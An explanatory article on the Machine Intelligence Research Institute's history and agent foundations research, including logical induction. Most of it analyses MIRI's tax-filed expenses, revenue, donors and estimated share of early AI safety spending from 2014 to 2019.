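# MIRI's Share of Early AI Safety Spending and Its 2018 Nondisclosure Policy

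## MIRI, the early field and two kinds of safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In the 2010s it was the field's largest independent research group. Its staff worked mainly on mathematical theory. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal. Working out how the early field divided its effort between theory and experiment therefore requires knowing how large MIRI was and what its unpublished research involved.

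### From the Singularity Institute to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a reference page on the field's events and grants. At first the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such a system safe. Besides research, it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in rationality.

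Most of that ended within a few months. In December 2012 Singularity University took over the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, as MIRI (2013) explained when it announced the new name. The rationality courses went to a separate nonprofit. The institute was left with research, and in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) committed most of it to mathematics.

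The reasons were rather practical. Few people knew enough to do good research on AI strategy, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis was not written down. By contrast, a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, even one who did not care about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Small workshops, at about $5,000 each, were also a cheap way to find out who was good at this work before hiring anyone. In an October 2013 conversation, one of MIRI's leaders said more bluntly that somebody had to start making technical progress, because no one else would. The transcript is on the site of Open Philanthropy, which later became a large funder of AI safety and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*,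 its public technical output that year roughly equaled that of all earlier years combined, though the earlier total was small.

### The agent foundations agenda

In December 2014 MIRI explained the purpose of its mathematical research in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers. "Agent foundations" became the name of the whole programme. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and the programme studies how an idealized agent should reason, make decisions and model a world that contains it.

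Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that reliably pursue the goals people give them, that tolerate their programmers' mistakes, and that have good goals to begin with. They gave most space to reliability, because they found the most workable problems there:

- **World-models.** Standard theories of ideal learning place the learner outside the world, receiving observations through a channel. A real machine is a piece of the world it is learning about.
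- **Decision theory.** Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two must make the same move and would both do better by cooperating.
- **Logical uncertainty.** A reasoner may know exactly how a machine works and still lack the time to deduce what it will do.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs some other ground for trusting it. Gödel's theorems block the obvious one, a proof that reasoning like its own is sound.

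Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue for beginning with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing automaton, reasoned that no mechanism could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that player because the tree is far too large, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical chess program is approximating and why its shortcuts might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence.

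They also distrusted testing as a substitute. One of their examples is a search algorithm meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed that solution.

The chess argument assumes that general intelligence has an underlying structure, like the game tree in chess, that a theorist like Shannon could identify. It also depends on theory coming before application, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application has come first. An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong doubted that a useful theory of safety could precede advanced machines. The commenter thought that safety and capability would have to develop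 together, and that even a primitive prototype helps enormously in thinking about safety.

### One result: logical induction

The programme's best-known product came out in September 2016. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduced the problem behind it to outside mathematicians by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody can compute that digit, and no observation of the world would help, since the definition of π settles the answer, but a sensible person would still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%.

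Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. Only someone who already knows every mathematical truth can obey the rule.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a rule about betting. The rule uses an imaginary market with one share for every mathematical statement. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. A slow process proves theorems while the market runs. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited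 sum. The rule covers only traders whose strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

This one condition has many consequences. Suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" sold for 30 cents at every large n, and no quick method could predict the digits. A trader who sold each share would collect 30 cents every time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining 20 cents a share on average. The condition rules out such endless profits, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The same reasoning applies if shares in "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" together cost more than a dollar. A trader can profit by selling both, since at most one will pay out. Because the trade can be repeated over many programs, the two prices must come to total no more than about a dollar, long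 before anyone has run the programs.

Garrabrant had been trying to combine two abilities, learning patterns in what is provable and learning statistical regularities such as the one in the digits of π. The simple methods for each had seemed incompatible, according to MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016). His solution is a computable algorithm, but it is extremely inefficient and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Specialists have kept using it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on it and calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty.

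In 2018 MIRI described the purpose of work like logical induction as "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect logical inductors to be used in products, and claimed only that logical induction gives a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics. This modest claim is hard for an outsider to evaluate.

### Who else worked on AI safety

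In 2014 the field was tiny. Seb Farquhar surveyed its budgets in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) and found the work split about evenly between MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI, founded in 2005, worked mostly on what it called macrostrategy, large questions about humanity's long-term prospects. Its director, Nick Bostrom, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

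Several newcomers entered the field over the next two years. OpenAI started in 2015, and its safety work picked up in 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened that year at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Google DeepMind was building a safety team, and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, was funding most of the academic projects. At the end of 2016, Farquhar still counted MIRI as the largest group, with seven research fellows. He estimated that DeepMind had three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived very recently, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, a research lab within Google, had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5.

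### Theoretical, empirical and strategy research

These groups did different kinds of work, and the boundaries matter for any attempt to add it up.

Theoretical research produces definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments. "Logical Induction," for example, includes no experiments on a learning system, and no such experiment would have confirmed or refuted its theorems.

Empirical research gets its results from experiments on machine learning systems, which learn their abilities from data. For example, researchers at FAR AI, a later research nonprofit, attacked programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level and measured how often the programs lost.

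Strategy research is the study of how AI is likely to develop and which actions now would help. Yudkowsky spent much of early 2013 on one such topic, "intelligence explosion microeconomics", or how fast an AI could become more intelligent by using its intelligence to improve itself. Much of FHI's work is also strategy research, so a total for the field that includes FHI covers more than technical research.

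The kind of result determines the category, so a project that involves writing code is not necessarily empirical. The software-based programme that MIRI began in 2017 is hard to classify because its staff built systems to test their intuitions, but their goal was still theoretical understanding.

### Did early work neglect machine learning?

People ask about MIRI's share largely because critics say the early field favoured theory about idealized agents and neglected the learning systems that companies were building. That criticism is stronger if MIRI received much of the money.

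Drexler, who was at FHI, made the conceptual case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He wrote that studies of superintelligence had typically pictured it as a mind in the form of a rational, utility-maximizing agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He argued that actual AI systems looked quite unlike minds and proposed starting instead from how developers produce them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, was harsher. He thought that past theory-only projects had not worked well and expected no better of the current ones.

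Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, disputed this in the same set of interviews. He argued that theory was the best option when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now favours empirical work because the models have changed. A commenter replied that some experiments were possible years before the field took them up. Researchers could have attacked Leela Zero, a strong Go program, when it became public in 2017, or studied the inner workings of narrower systems.

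Stuart Russell's history of the field in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is relevant to Drexler's point. Early AI researchers defined intelligence as rationality, meaning that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its choices are likely to achieve its goals. MIRI's idealized agent was therefore the standard model in mainstream AI. Using it was not eccentric, but MIRI can still be criticized for neglecting neural networks, which mainstream researchers who shared the model were also training.

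Richard Ngo, who has worked on safety at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the field made the opposite mistake. In *What just happened?* (2026) he argues that "pragmatic" alignment research, which stays close to current systems, helped the leading companies push towards more powerful AI in the name of safety. A summary of his argument, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, also argues that researchers gave up clear thinking about general AI to conform to machine learning's way of framing things. On this view, the early preference for theory was a strength that the field later lost.

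In *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, closer to machine learning. It also compared its approach with that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. Amodei and Olah started with the problems most applicable to existing systems, while MIRI's agent foundations work started with the least understood problems, because MIRI expected those to need the most work. MIRI's researchers later found most of the second agenda's problems too intractable to focus on heavily.

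The charge looks strongest for 2014, when the field consisted of little besides FHI's macrostrategy and a MIRI agenda that, in Farquhar's description, placed little emphasis on deep learning. It weakens for later years, as the industry safety teams and CHAI grew. Hubinger's defence also weakens over those years, because there was more and more to experiment on. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on what MIRI did from 2017 onwards, the period with the least public information.

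### Spending, grants and research output

One could measure the money organisations spent, the grants funders awarded them, or the research they produced, and the answers can differ greatly. In 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, eight times the $3.75 million it granted to MIRI. Yet a few months earlier, Farquhar had counted at least four times as many safety researchers at MIRI as at OpenAI. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI was a general AI laboratory and safety was one part of its work.

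Grant totals can also misrepresent yearly spending, because a grant that covers several years may be recorded in one. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, $55 million to cover five years. A table of grants lists the whole sum under 2019, though even spending would come to $11 million a year. Spending is itself an imperfect measure of research, since companies pay high salaries and a dollar buys less research there than at a nonprofit.

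All three measures depend on who counts as part of the field. Gavin Leech, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, objected that the usual totals leave out academics who work on relevant problems, such as verification and transparency, for reasons other than AI safety. Counting them would shrink MIRI's share.

Counting research output avoids the accounting problems but has others. *Logical Induction* is more than 120 pages long with its appendices, but it counts as one paper, just as a short workshop note does. A count of papers also covers only what an organisation releases. After November 2018 MIRI continued to pay its researchers but kept most of their new results internal, so its published output could fall relative to its spending even if its staff worked as hard as before.

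## What MIRI spent, from its tax filings

MIRI's spending is much easier to establish than its research output, because a US nonprofit of its size must file a public return, the full Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service every year. The full form is required of nonprofits with at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets. It lists the year's income and expenses, year-end assets and liabilities, and the pay of officers and the best-paid staff. It also divides expenses among programmes (the charitable work itself), management and fundraising.

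An officer signs each Form 990 under penalty of perjury, and outside accountants also checked MIRI's accounts. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, they reviewed the accounts for 2014 and 2015, which is less thorough than an audit, and audited them from 2016 on. Safety teams inside companies or universities don't file their own Form 990s, so few other groups in the early field left figures this exact.

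### Six years of returns

The main figures are on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page in a database of nonprofits run by ProPublica, a news organisation. MIRI's tax year is the calendar year. Net assets are what it owned minus what it owed.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |
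| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
| Total | $21,549,115 | $16,198,870 | |

MIRI spent about $16.2 million from 2014 through 2019, 60% of it in the last two years. Its best-known work, the two public research agendas and logical induction, dates from 2014 to 2016, so anyone who judges MIRI by that work is looking at years that account for only 27% of the spending. MIRI spent 37% in 2019 alone, the first full year after it announced its nondisclosure policy.

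### Revenue and reserves

Revenue over the same period was about $21.5 million, a third more than expenses. Revenue peaked in 2017 and then fell, while expenses rose every year and nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019. Measuring MIRI by revenue would therefore suggest that it shrank in the years when its spending grew fastest. For 2017, MIRI's share of the field would be 2.8 times as large if calculated from revenue instead of expenses.

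Most of the difference between revenue and expenses went into reserves. MIRI's net assets rose from $3.1 million at the end of 2016 to $8.9 million at the end of 2018. This increase differs from the gap between revenue and expenses because changes in the value of investments affect net assets but do not count as revenue. In 2018 MIRI had an unrealised investment loss of $788,889, according to Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a third-party copy of the data from its tax return.

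MIRI kept these reserves deliberately. When it launched its fundraiser in December 2017, it said that it used to aim for enough money to cover one year, but now thought a year and a half more appropriate for an organisation of its size (MIRI 2017). Its net assets at the end of 2018 were enough to cover about 18 months at its 2019 rate of spending.

Another problem with the 2014 revenue figure is that MIRI switched that year from cash accounting, which records money when it arrives, to accrual accounting, which records it when it is due. The switch produced a one-off adjustment of $663,840, which the tax rules spread over four years. As a result, MIRI's own accounts for 2014 show $497,880 more revenue than its tax return, according to Civic Intelligence. The expenses are identical in both. Expenses are clearly the better guide to how much work MIRI did in a year.

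### Who gave the money

Donations and grants supplied $21.0 million of the $21.5 million. The public copy of the return omits donors' names, so the details have to come from MIRI and its funders. These are large gifts from 2014 to 2019 whose dates and amounts they have published:

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |
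| Open Philanthropy | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| Anonymous, in Ether | 2017 | $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, in Ether | 2017 | $764,970 |
| Christian Calderon, in Bitcoin | 2017 | $367,575 |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, poker players, in Bitcoin | 2017 | $295,899 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | $200,000 |

Open Philanthropy made its first grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and the second was more than seven times as large. The third appears in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), and Open Philanthropy increased it that November. All three were general support grants, which MIRI could spend as it chose. A separate $150,000 grant was for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

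Lists of grants record the whole $3.75 million grant under 2017, but in its review of the year MIRI (2018) counted only the first instalment, $1.25 million, towards the $5,849,500 it had raised. The contributions on its tax return are within about $3,000 of that total, so the return evidently leaves out the later instalments too.

If the other two instalments arrived on schedule, Open Philanthropy had paid MIRI at least $4.25 million in general support by the end of 2019, or about $6.9 million if MIRI had also received the whole 2019 award by then. Either total is between a fifth and a third of all the donations and grants MIRI received in the six years. An estimate of MIRI's size based only on grants from Open Philanthropy, its largest institutional funder, would therefore miss most of its income.

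Much of the rest came from cryptocurrency gifts, driven by a rise in prices. These gifts made up about 42% of contributions in 2017, and the four in the table account for nearly all of that. Without cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI still raised about $3.4 million, 1.5 times its 2016 total. It had 745 donors in 2017. Apart from the cryptocurrency gifts in the table, Open Philanthropy's instalment and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's $200,000, MIRI received about $2.0 million, or roughly $2,700 from each of the other donors on average.

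The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new nonprofit in 2017, made grants with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. MIRI lists BERI among the donors that have given at least $500,000 in total, so at least $300,000 must have come after 2017. Most of that probably arrived in 2018 or 2019, because BERI handed Tallinn's grantmaking to another fund in 2019, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The list also includes an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. It gives no amounts, so it does not show how much of MIRI's 2018 income came from this investor. By late November 2018, MIRI had raised about $4.3 million in all.

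### Forecasts and growth

MIRI grew faster than it had planned. In December 2017 it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but its spending reached $3.5 million in 2018. In its next fundraiser, MIRI (2018) explained that the unexpected donations of 2017 had allowed it to recruit more widely. The large gifts of 2017 therefore raised its expenses in later years.

In the same post, MIRI forecast that it would spend $4.4 million to $5.5 million in 2019, with a best estimate of $4.8 million. It spent $6.05 million, 10% above the top of the range and 73% above what it had expected two years earlier.

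MIRI (2019) called the expansion of its research staff its biggest source of expense growth and wrote that salaries made up "the vast majority" of its expenses. At the end of 2017, it had set out to add about ten research staff in two years. It had added only two by November 2018 but eight by a year later. A ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20.

The returns support the first claim better than the second. Wages rose by about $1.27 million between 2018 and 2019, accounting for 53% of the increase in total expenses. They were the largest cost in both years, also at 53% of all expenses. Adding benefits and payroll taxes brings the 2018 share to 62%, and counting every payment for contract services as pay would bring it to 72%.

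Some of the overrun may have come from moving offices. MIRI expected the cost of the move to be very large and hard to predict, and left it out of its forecast. When MIRI reported the overrun, it said only that the total matched the higher end of estimates it had revised in early 2019, without separating spending on hiring from spending on the move.

### Research and everything else

The division into programmes, management and fundraising gives a rough idea of how much went to research. These are the figures for four of the six years:

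| Year | Programmes | Management | Fundraising | Programme share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $418,511 | $480,755 | $48,521 | 44% |
| 2015 | $979,878 | $655,501 | $17,184 | 59% |
| 2016 | $1,255,511 | $440,092 | $69,133 | 71% |
| 2018 | $2,625,763 | $1,011,287 | $23,500 | 72% |

Legal fees, which MIRI records under management, fell from 11% of its expenses in 2014 and 10% in 2015 to about 1% in 2018. MIRI also changed where it recorded employee benefits, putting all of them under management in 2014 and 2015 but more than 90% under programmes in 2018. For these reasons, the figures above do not show a steady shift from administration to research.

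"Management" also includes some costs of supporting research. MIRI spent $229,911 on its premises in 2018 and recorded $223,336 of that as management, although researchers used the offices too. It reported spending at least $2.56 million that year on research itself, or 70% of its expenses. If all of management counts as support for research, and only outreach and fundraising are excluded, the upper bound is $3.57 million, or 98%. Both figures are defensible, but a comparison with another group has to use the one that matches how that group counts its rent and administration.

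MIRI spent $21,066 on conferences and meetings in 2014 and $309,926 in 2015, when it held six summer workshops and sponsored a three-week fellowship programme. It spent $273,568 in 2018. Its workshops are hard to classify as either research or outreach. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 describes that year's research workshops under outreach, whereas the 2015 return treats the summer workshops as part of the research programme. The workshops were also partly a way to recruit. In 2019 MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists, each four and a half days long, and drew most of its hires and job trials from them.

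MIRI also gave a small share of its money to other organizations. In 2014 it gave $20,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that had taken over MIRI's rationality courses, and in 2015 it gave $20,000 to the University of California for Stuart Russell's research. A total for the field that includes spending by both MIRI and the recipients counts these grants twice.

The same problem is harder to correct in the case of AI Impacts, a project on strategic questions about advanced AI whose money MIRI administered. Open Philanthropy, for example, granted AI Impacts $50,000 "via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" some time after an earlier round of support in June 2018. Such money can enter MIRI's revenue, and its expenses once AI Impacts spends it, although it pays for strategy research outside MIRI's own programmes. The 2018 return lists no grants to US organisations,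 so any AI Impacts costs on MIRI's books that year were probably mixed in with ordinary items such as wages and fees, where an outsider cannot identify them.

That grant is less than 1% of MIRI's 2019 spending, so it barely affects the total. But AI Impacts had other funding, and the returns do not show its full cost. It is safest to treat MIRI's expenses as slightly overstating its own work, and to check for overlap before adding AI Impacts to a field total as a separate item.

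In its 2018 return, MIRI reported all its research as a single sum of $2,559,476. This covered both its existing agenda and the "new research directions" it had begun in 2017, with no separate cost for either. MIRI planned to hire ten people in 2018 and 2019, mostly software engineers, and was recruiting much more slowly for agent foundations. If it hired as planned, most of the growth in its research spending probably went to the newer, largely undisclosed programme.

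## MIRI's share of the field's spending

MIRI's share is its expenses divided by the whole field's spending. Its tax filings give its exact expenses, but nobody kept accounts for the field, and there seems to be no suitable published estimate for 2018 or 2019. On the best totals available, MIRI accounted for about half of the field's spending in 2014 and 2015, and for between 20% and 28% in each of the next four years. Its share of spending on technical research, which excludes the groups that study strategy, was higher, at about 40% for the six years together.

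### How Farquhar counted the field

The most detailed count for the early years is Farquhar's February 2017 survey, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. He included groups that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the danger that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A group qualified if it described itself as working on AI safety or if people in the field pointed him to it. If a group also did other work, he estimated the share devoted to safety from its list of projects.

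Farquhar took MIRI's budget from its 2016 fundraising page, FHI's from a conversation, and those of several university centres from press announcements. He guessed a few others.

Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar talked to researchers inside and outside the companies, estimated how much of each person's time went to safety, and multiplied by $300,000 a year to cover salary, overheads and computing. His figure of $1.0 million for DeepMind in 2016 therefore represents about 3.3 full-time researchers, and his $150,000 for Google Brain represents half a full-time researcher. Because the $300,000 includes overheads, the comparable figure for MIRI is its total expenses, not just the part it reported as research.

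Farquhar also had to estimate when recipients spent their grants. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first round in 2015, but universities usually take months to release such money. He assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. These grants make up 33 of the 45 entries in his data. Most are tiny, but for 2016 they add up to about $1.8 million, as much as MIRI spent that year.

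Grouped by type, his entries look like this, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| FHI and its AI strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Industry safety teams | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Farquhar's total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |

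The 2017 entries add up to about $10.1 million, a little short of the total on Farquhar's chart. He also gave a 2017 total of $9.09 million, which leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality because its budget for that year was not yet public.

### MIRI's share from 2014 to 2017

MIRI's filed expenses were 54% of Farquhar's total for 2014, 50% for 2015, 27% for 2016 and 20% for 2017. With the lower total, the 2017 share is 23%.

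Nearly all the uncertainty in MIRI's share comes from the totals for the field. Farquhar's figures for MIRI are within 1% of the expenses in ProPublica's database for 2014, 2015 and 2016. His forecast of MIRI's 2017 spending was about 6% too low.

MIRI's share fell while its budget grew. It spent more than twice as much in 2017 as in 2014, but Farquhar's total for the field rose sixfold over the same period. Most of the field's growth up to 2016 came from company teams and the Future of Life Institute's grants, neither of which appears in his figures for 2014.

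Farquhar's totals also include strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training. His totals for technical research alone are $0.95 million for 2014, $2.35 million for 2015, $4.66 million for 2016 and $5.66 million for 2017, and MIRI's shares of these are 100%, 70%, 38% and 38%. The 2014 share is 100% partly because he classified all of FHI's work as strategy, though he noted that FHI did a limited amount of technical research. MIRI's technical share hardly changed between 2016 and 2017, so on Farquhar's forecast the further fall in its overall share came from growth in other kinds of work.

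### How much the assumptions matter

Farquhar warned that his industry figures were very rough and that his schedule for the grants would be wrong for individual recipients. Changing either assumption gives these shares for MIRI:

| Assumption | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's totals as published | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Industry researchers cost $150,000 each | 56% | 31% | 22% |
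| Industry researchers cost $600,000 each | 42% | 22% | 17% |
| All Future of Life Institute grants count in 2015 | 20% | 37% | 24% |

Halving or doubling the assumed cost of an industry researcher changes MIRI's 2016 share by only four or five percentage points, because there were so few such researchers. Their hiring dates have a similar effect. Farquhar attributed $1.0 million in spending to DeepMind for 2016, although most of its safety researchers had arrived right at the end of the year. If DeepMind instead spent $400,000, his estimate for 2015, MIRI's 2016 share would be 30%.

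The timing of the grants can matter much more. The Future of Life Institute's first round comes to roughly $4.8 million in Farquhar's data. Counting all of it in 2015, as a table of grants would, lowers MIRI's share that year from 50% to 20%. Farquhar's method measures research better, since the recipients could have done little with the money by December 2015. Small errors in his schedule for when they spent it have little effect on MIRI's share. If they had spent equal thirds in 2016, 2017 and 2018, MIRI's share in 2016 would be 28%.

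The 2014 figure of 54% depends on a single number, the $800,000 for FHI that Farquhar got from a conversation. MIRI's share of the field was 70% if the true amount was $400,000, and 44% if it was $1.2 million. MIRI was certainly a large part of the field in 2014, but 54% is a rough estimate.

His figures exaggerate the later decline in MIRI's share because they include $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality in 2017 but nothing for 2015, although he noted that it had spent $920,000 that year. MIRI's share roughly halves whether the center is included in both years (from 39% to 20%) or left out of both (from 50% to 22%).

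Farquhar tried not to count money twice when one group passed it to another, but admitted that he might have failed. He did fail at least once, because his 2016 data include about $110,000 in Future of Life Institute grants to MIRI and AI Impacts on top of MIRI's full budget. Removing the $110,000 raises MIRI's share by less than half a percentage point.

A wider definition of the field would change the result far more. Farquhar left out people working on near-term AI policy and the academics whom Gavin Leech wants to count. Leech has argued that the academic contribution is at least of the same order as the self-described field's. If the two were equal, every share above would halve. The wider definition is reasonable for measuring all the research that might help with safety, but less useful for judging how a small community of donors and researchers divided its own money, which is what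 critics of MIRI's prominence usually have in mind.

High company salaries distort the comparison too. Farquhar pointed out that a lightly funded nonprofit researcher who moved to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without a similar rise in output. This matters less for MIRI than his example suggests, because in 2016 MIRI spent about $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, not far below the $300,000 he assumed for companies.

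### Is there a better figure for 2017?

Farquhar called his 2017 numbers a very loose guess. He had not asked the new centres how quickly they could hire, and he left out the Future of Life Institute's second round of grants and a centre that the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning.

No one seems to have recounted the spending after the year ended. *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*, a blog post calling for more alignment research, gives a total of about $9 million a year, with $5 million going to 24 technical projects and $4 million to 20 related ones. But this total comes from adding up entries in Farquhar's own database, so it doesn't independently confirm his figure of $9.09 million. The post also says that Farquhar used a much more liberal definition of alignment research than its own. A stricter definition would shrink the total and probably raise MIRI's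 share, since few people would exclude MIRI.

The largest uncertainty in the 2017 estimate is OpenAI's safety spending. Farquhar forecast that OpenAI would spend $450,000 on safety, enough for one and a half researchers. Open Philanthropy then granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Replacing Farquhar's figure with a full $10 million for 2017 would cut MIRI's share to 11%. That is too low, because safety was only one part of OpenAI's work, but it shows that MIRI's share depends heavily on how much of a company's work is counted as safety. Without better data, 20% to 23% remains the most reasonable estimate for 2017.

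### Published totals for 2018 and 2019

Farquhar's series ends with his forecast, and nothing published since continues it. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, has produced the closest thing to a continuous series by adding up each year's grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. His totals count multi-year grants in the year of the award, and they omit smaller funders, many individual donations and the money companies spend on their own teams. He estimated company spending separately, at about $32 million a year, but only for around 2023. Two of the four companies in that estimate, Anthropic and Conjecture, did not exist in 2019.

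One widely quoted figure for 2019 is $40 million a year in funding for AI risk, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). MIRI's 2019 expenses were 15% of that figure. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with money and time.

The comparison is poor, though. 80,000 Hours got its $40 million by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, making minor adjustments, and adding part of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors. That three-year average should be compared with MIRI's average expenses over the same years, which were $3.9 million, or 10% of the total. Two awards probably account for most of the rest. OpenAI's $30 million and the $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology would add more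 than $28 million a year to a three-year average. If the total includes both in full, about $12 million a year remains for everyone else, and MIRI's spending equals a third of that.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on reducing risk from AI in 2020. MIRI spent $7.7 million that year, according to ProPublica, so its share could have been between 15% and 77%. A better estimate for 2018 and 2019 has to start from what each organisation spent.

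### A total built from reported spending

An annual review of AI safety charities, written for donors, lists the spending of many groups in both years. Besides MIRI, the clearest examples of nonprofit or university groups doing technical safety research are CHAI (Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley) and Ought. Ought was a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to oversee AI systems by breaking hard questions into small parts that people could check.

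| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $3.66 million | $6.05 million |
| CHAI | $1.45 million | $2.00 million |
| Ought | $0.50 million | $1.00 million |
| MIRI's share of the three | 65% | 67% |

The review's figures for MIRI, $3.75 million and $6.0 million, are within 3% of those in MIRI's tax filings. This is some reason to trust the review's figures for the other groups, which are harder to check.

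So MIRI spent two thirds of this group's money in 2019. That fraction is an upper bound on MIRI's share of technical work, because the group leaves out most of the field. It excludes DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, independent researchers, and university researchers outside CHAI, including those still spending Future of Life Institute money. On Farquhar's schedule, about $1.5 million of the institute's first round of grants remained for 2018 and later. The group also excludes FHI, which published technical papers on learning human preferences and keeping AI systems under control.

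Some spending that appears to be missing from the field's total is rightly left out. BERI granted $1.6 million between December 2018 and November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI, but adding these grants to the recipients' own spending would count the money twice. AI Impacts spent about $316,000 in 2019, some or all of which may already be included in MIRI's expenses. Subtracting the full amount from those expenses would lower MIRI's share by about one percentage point.

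### The effect of industry teams

The most important omission from the total is industry spending. If companies employed 20 safety researchers in 2019, at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, including them would add $6 million to the total, as much as MIRI's whole budget, and lower MIRI's share from 67% to 40%.

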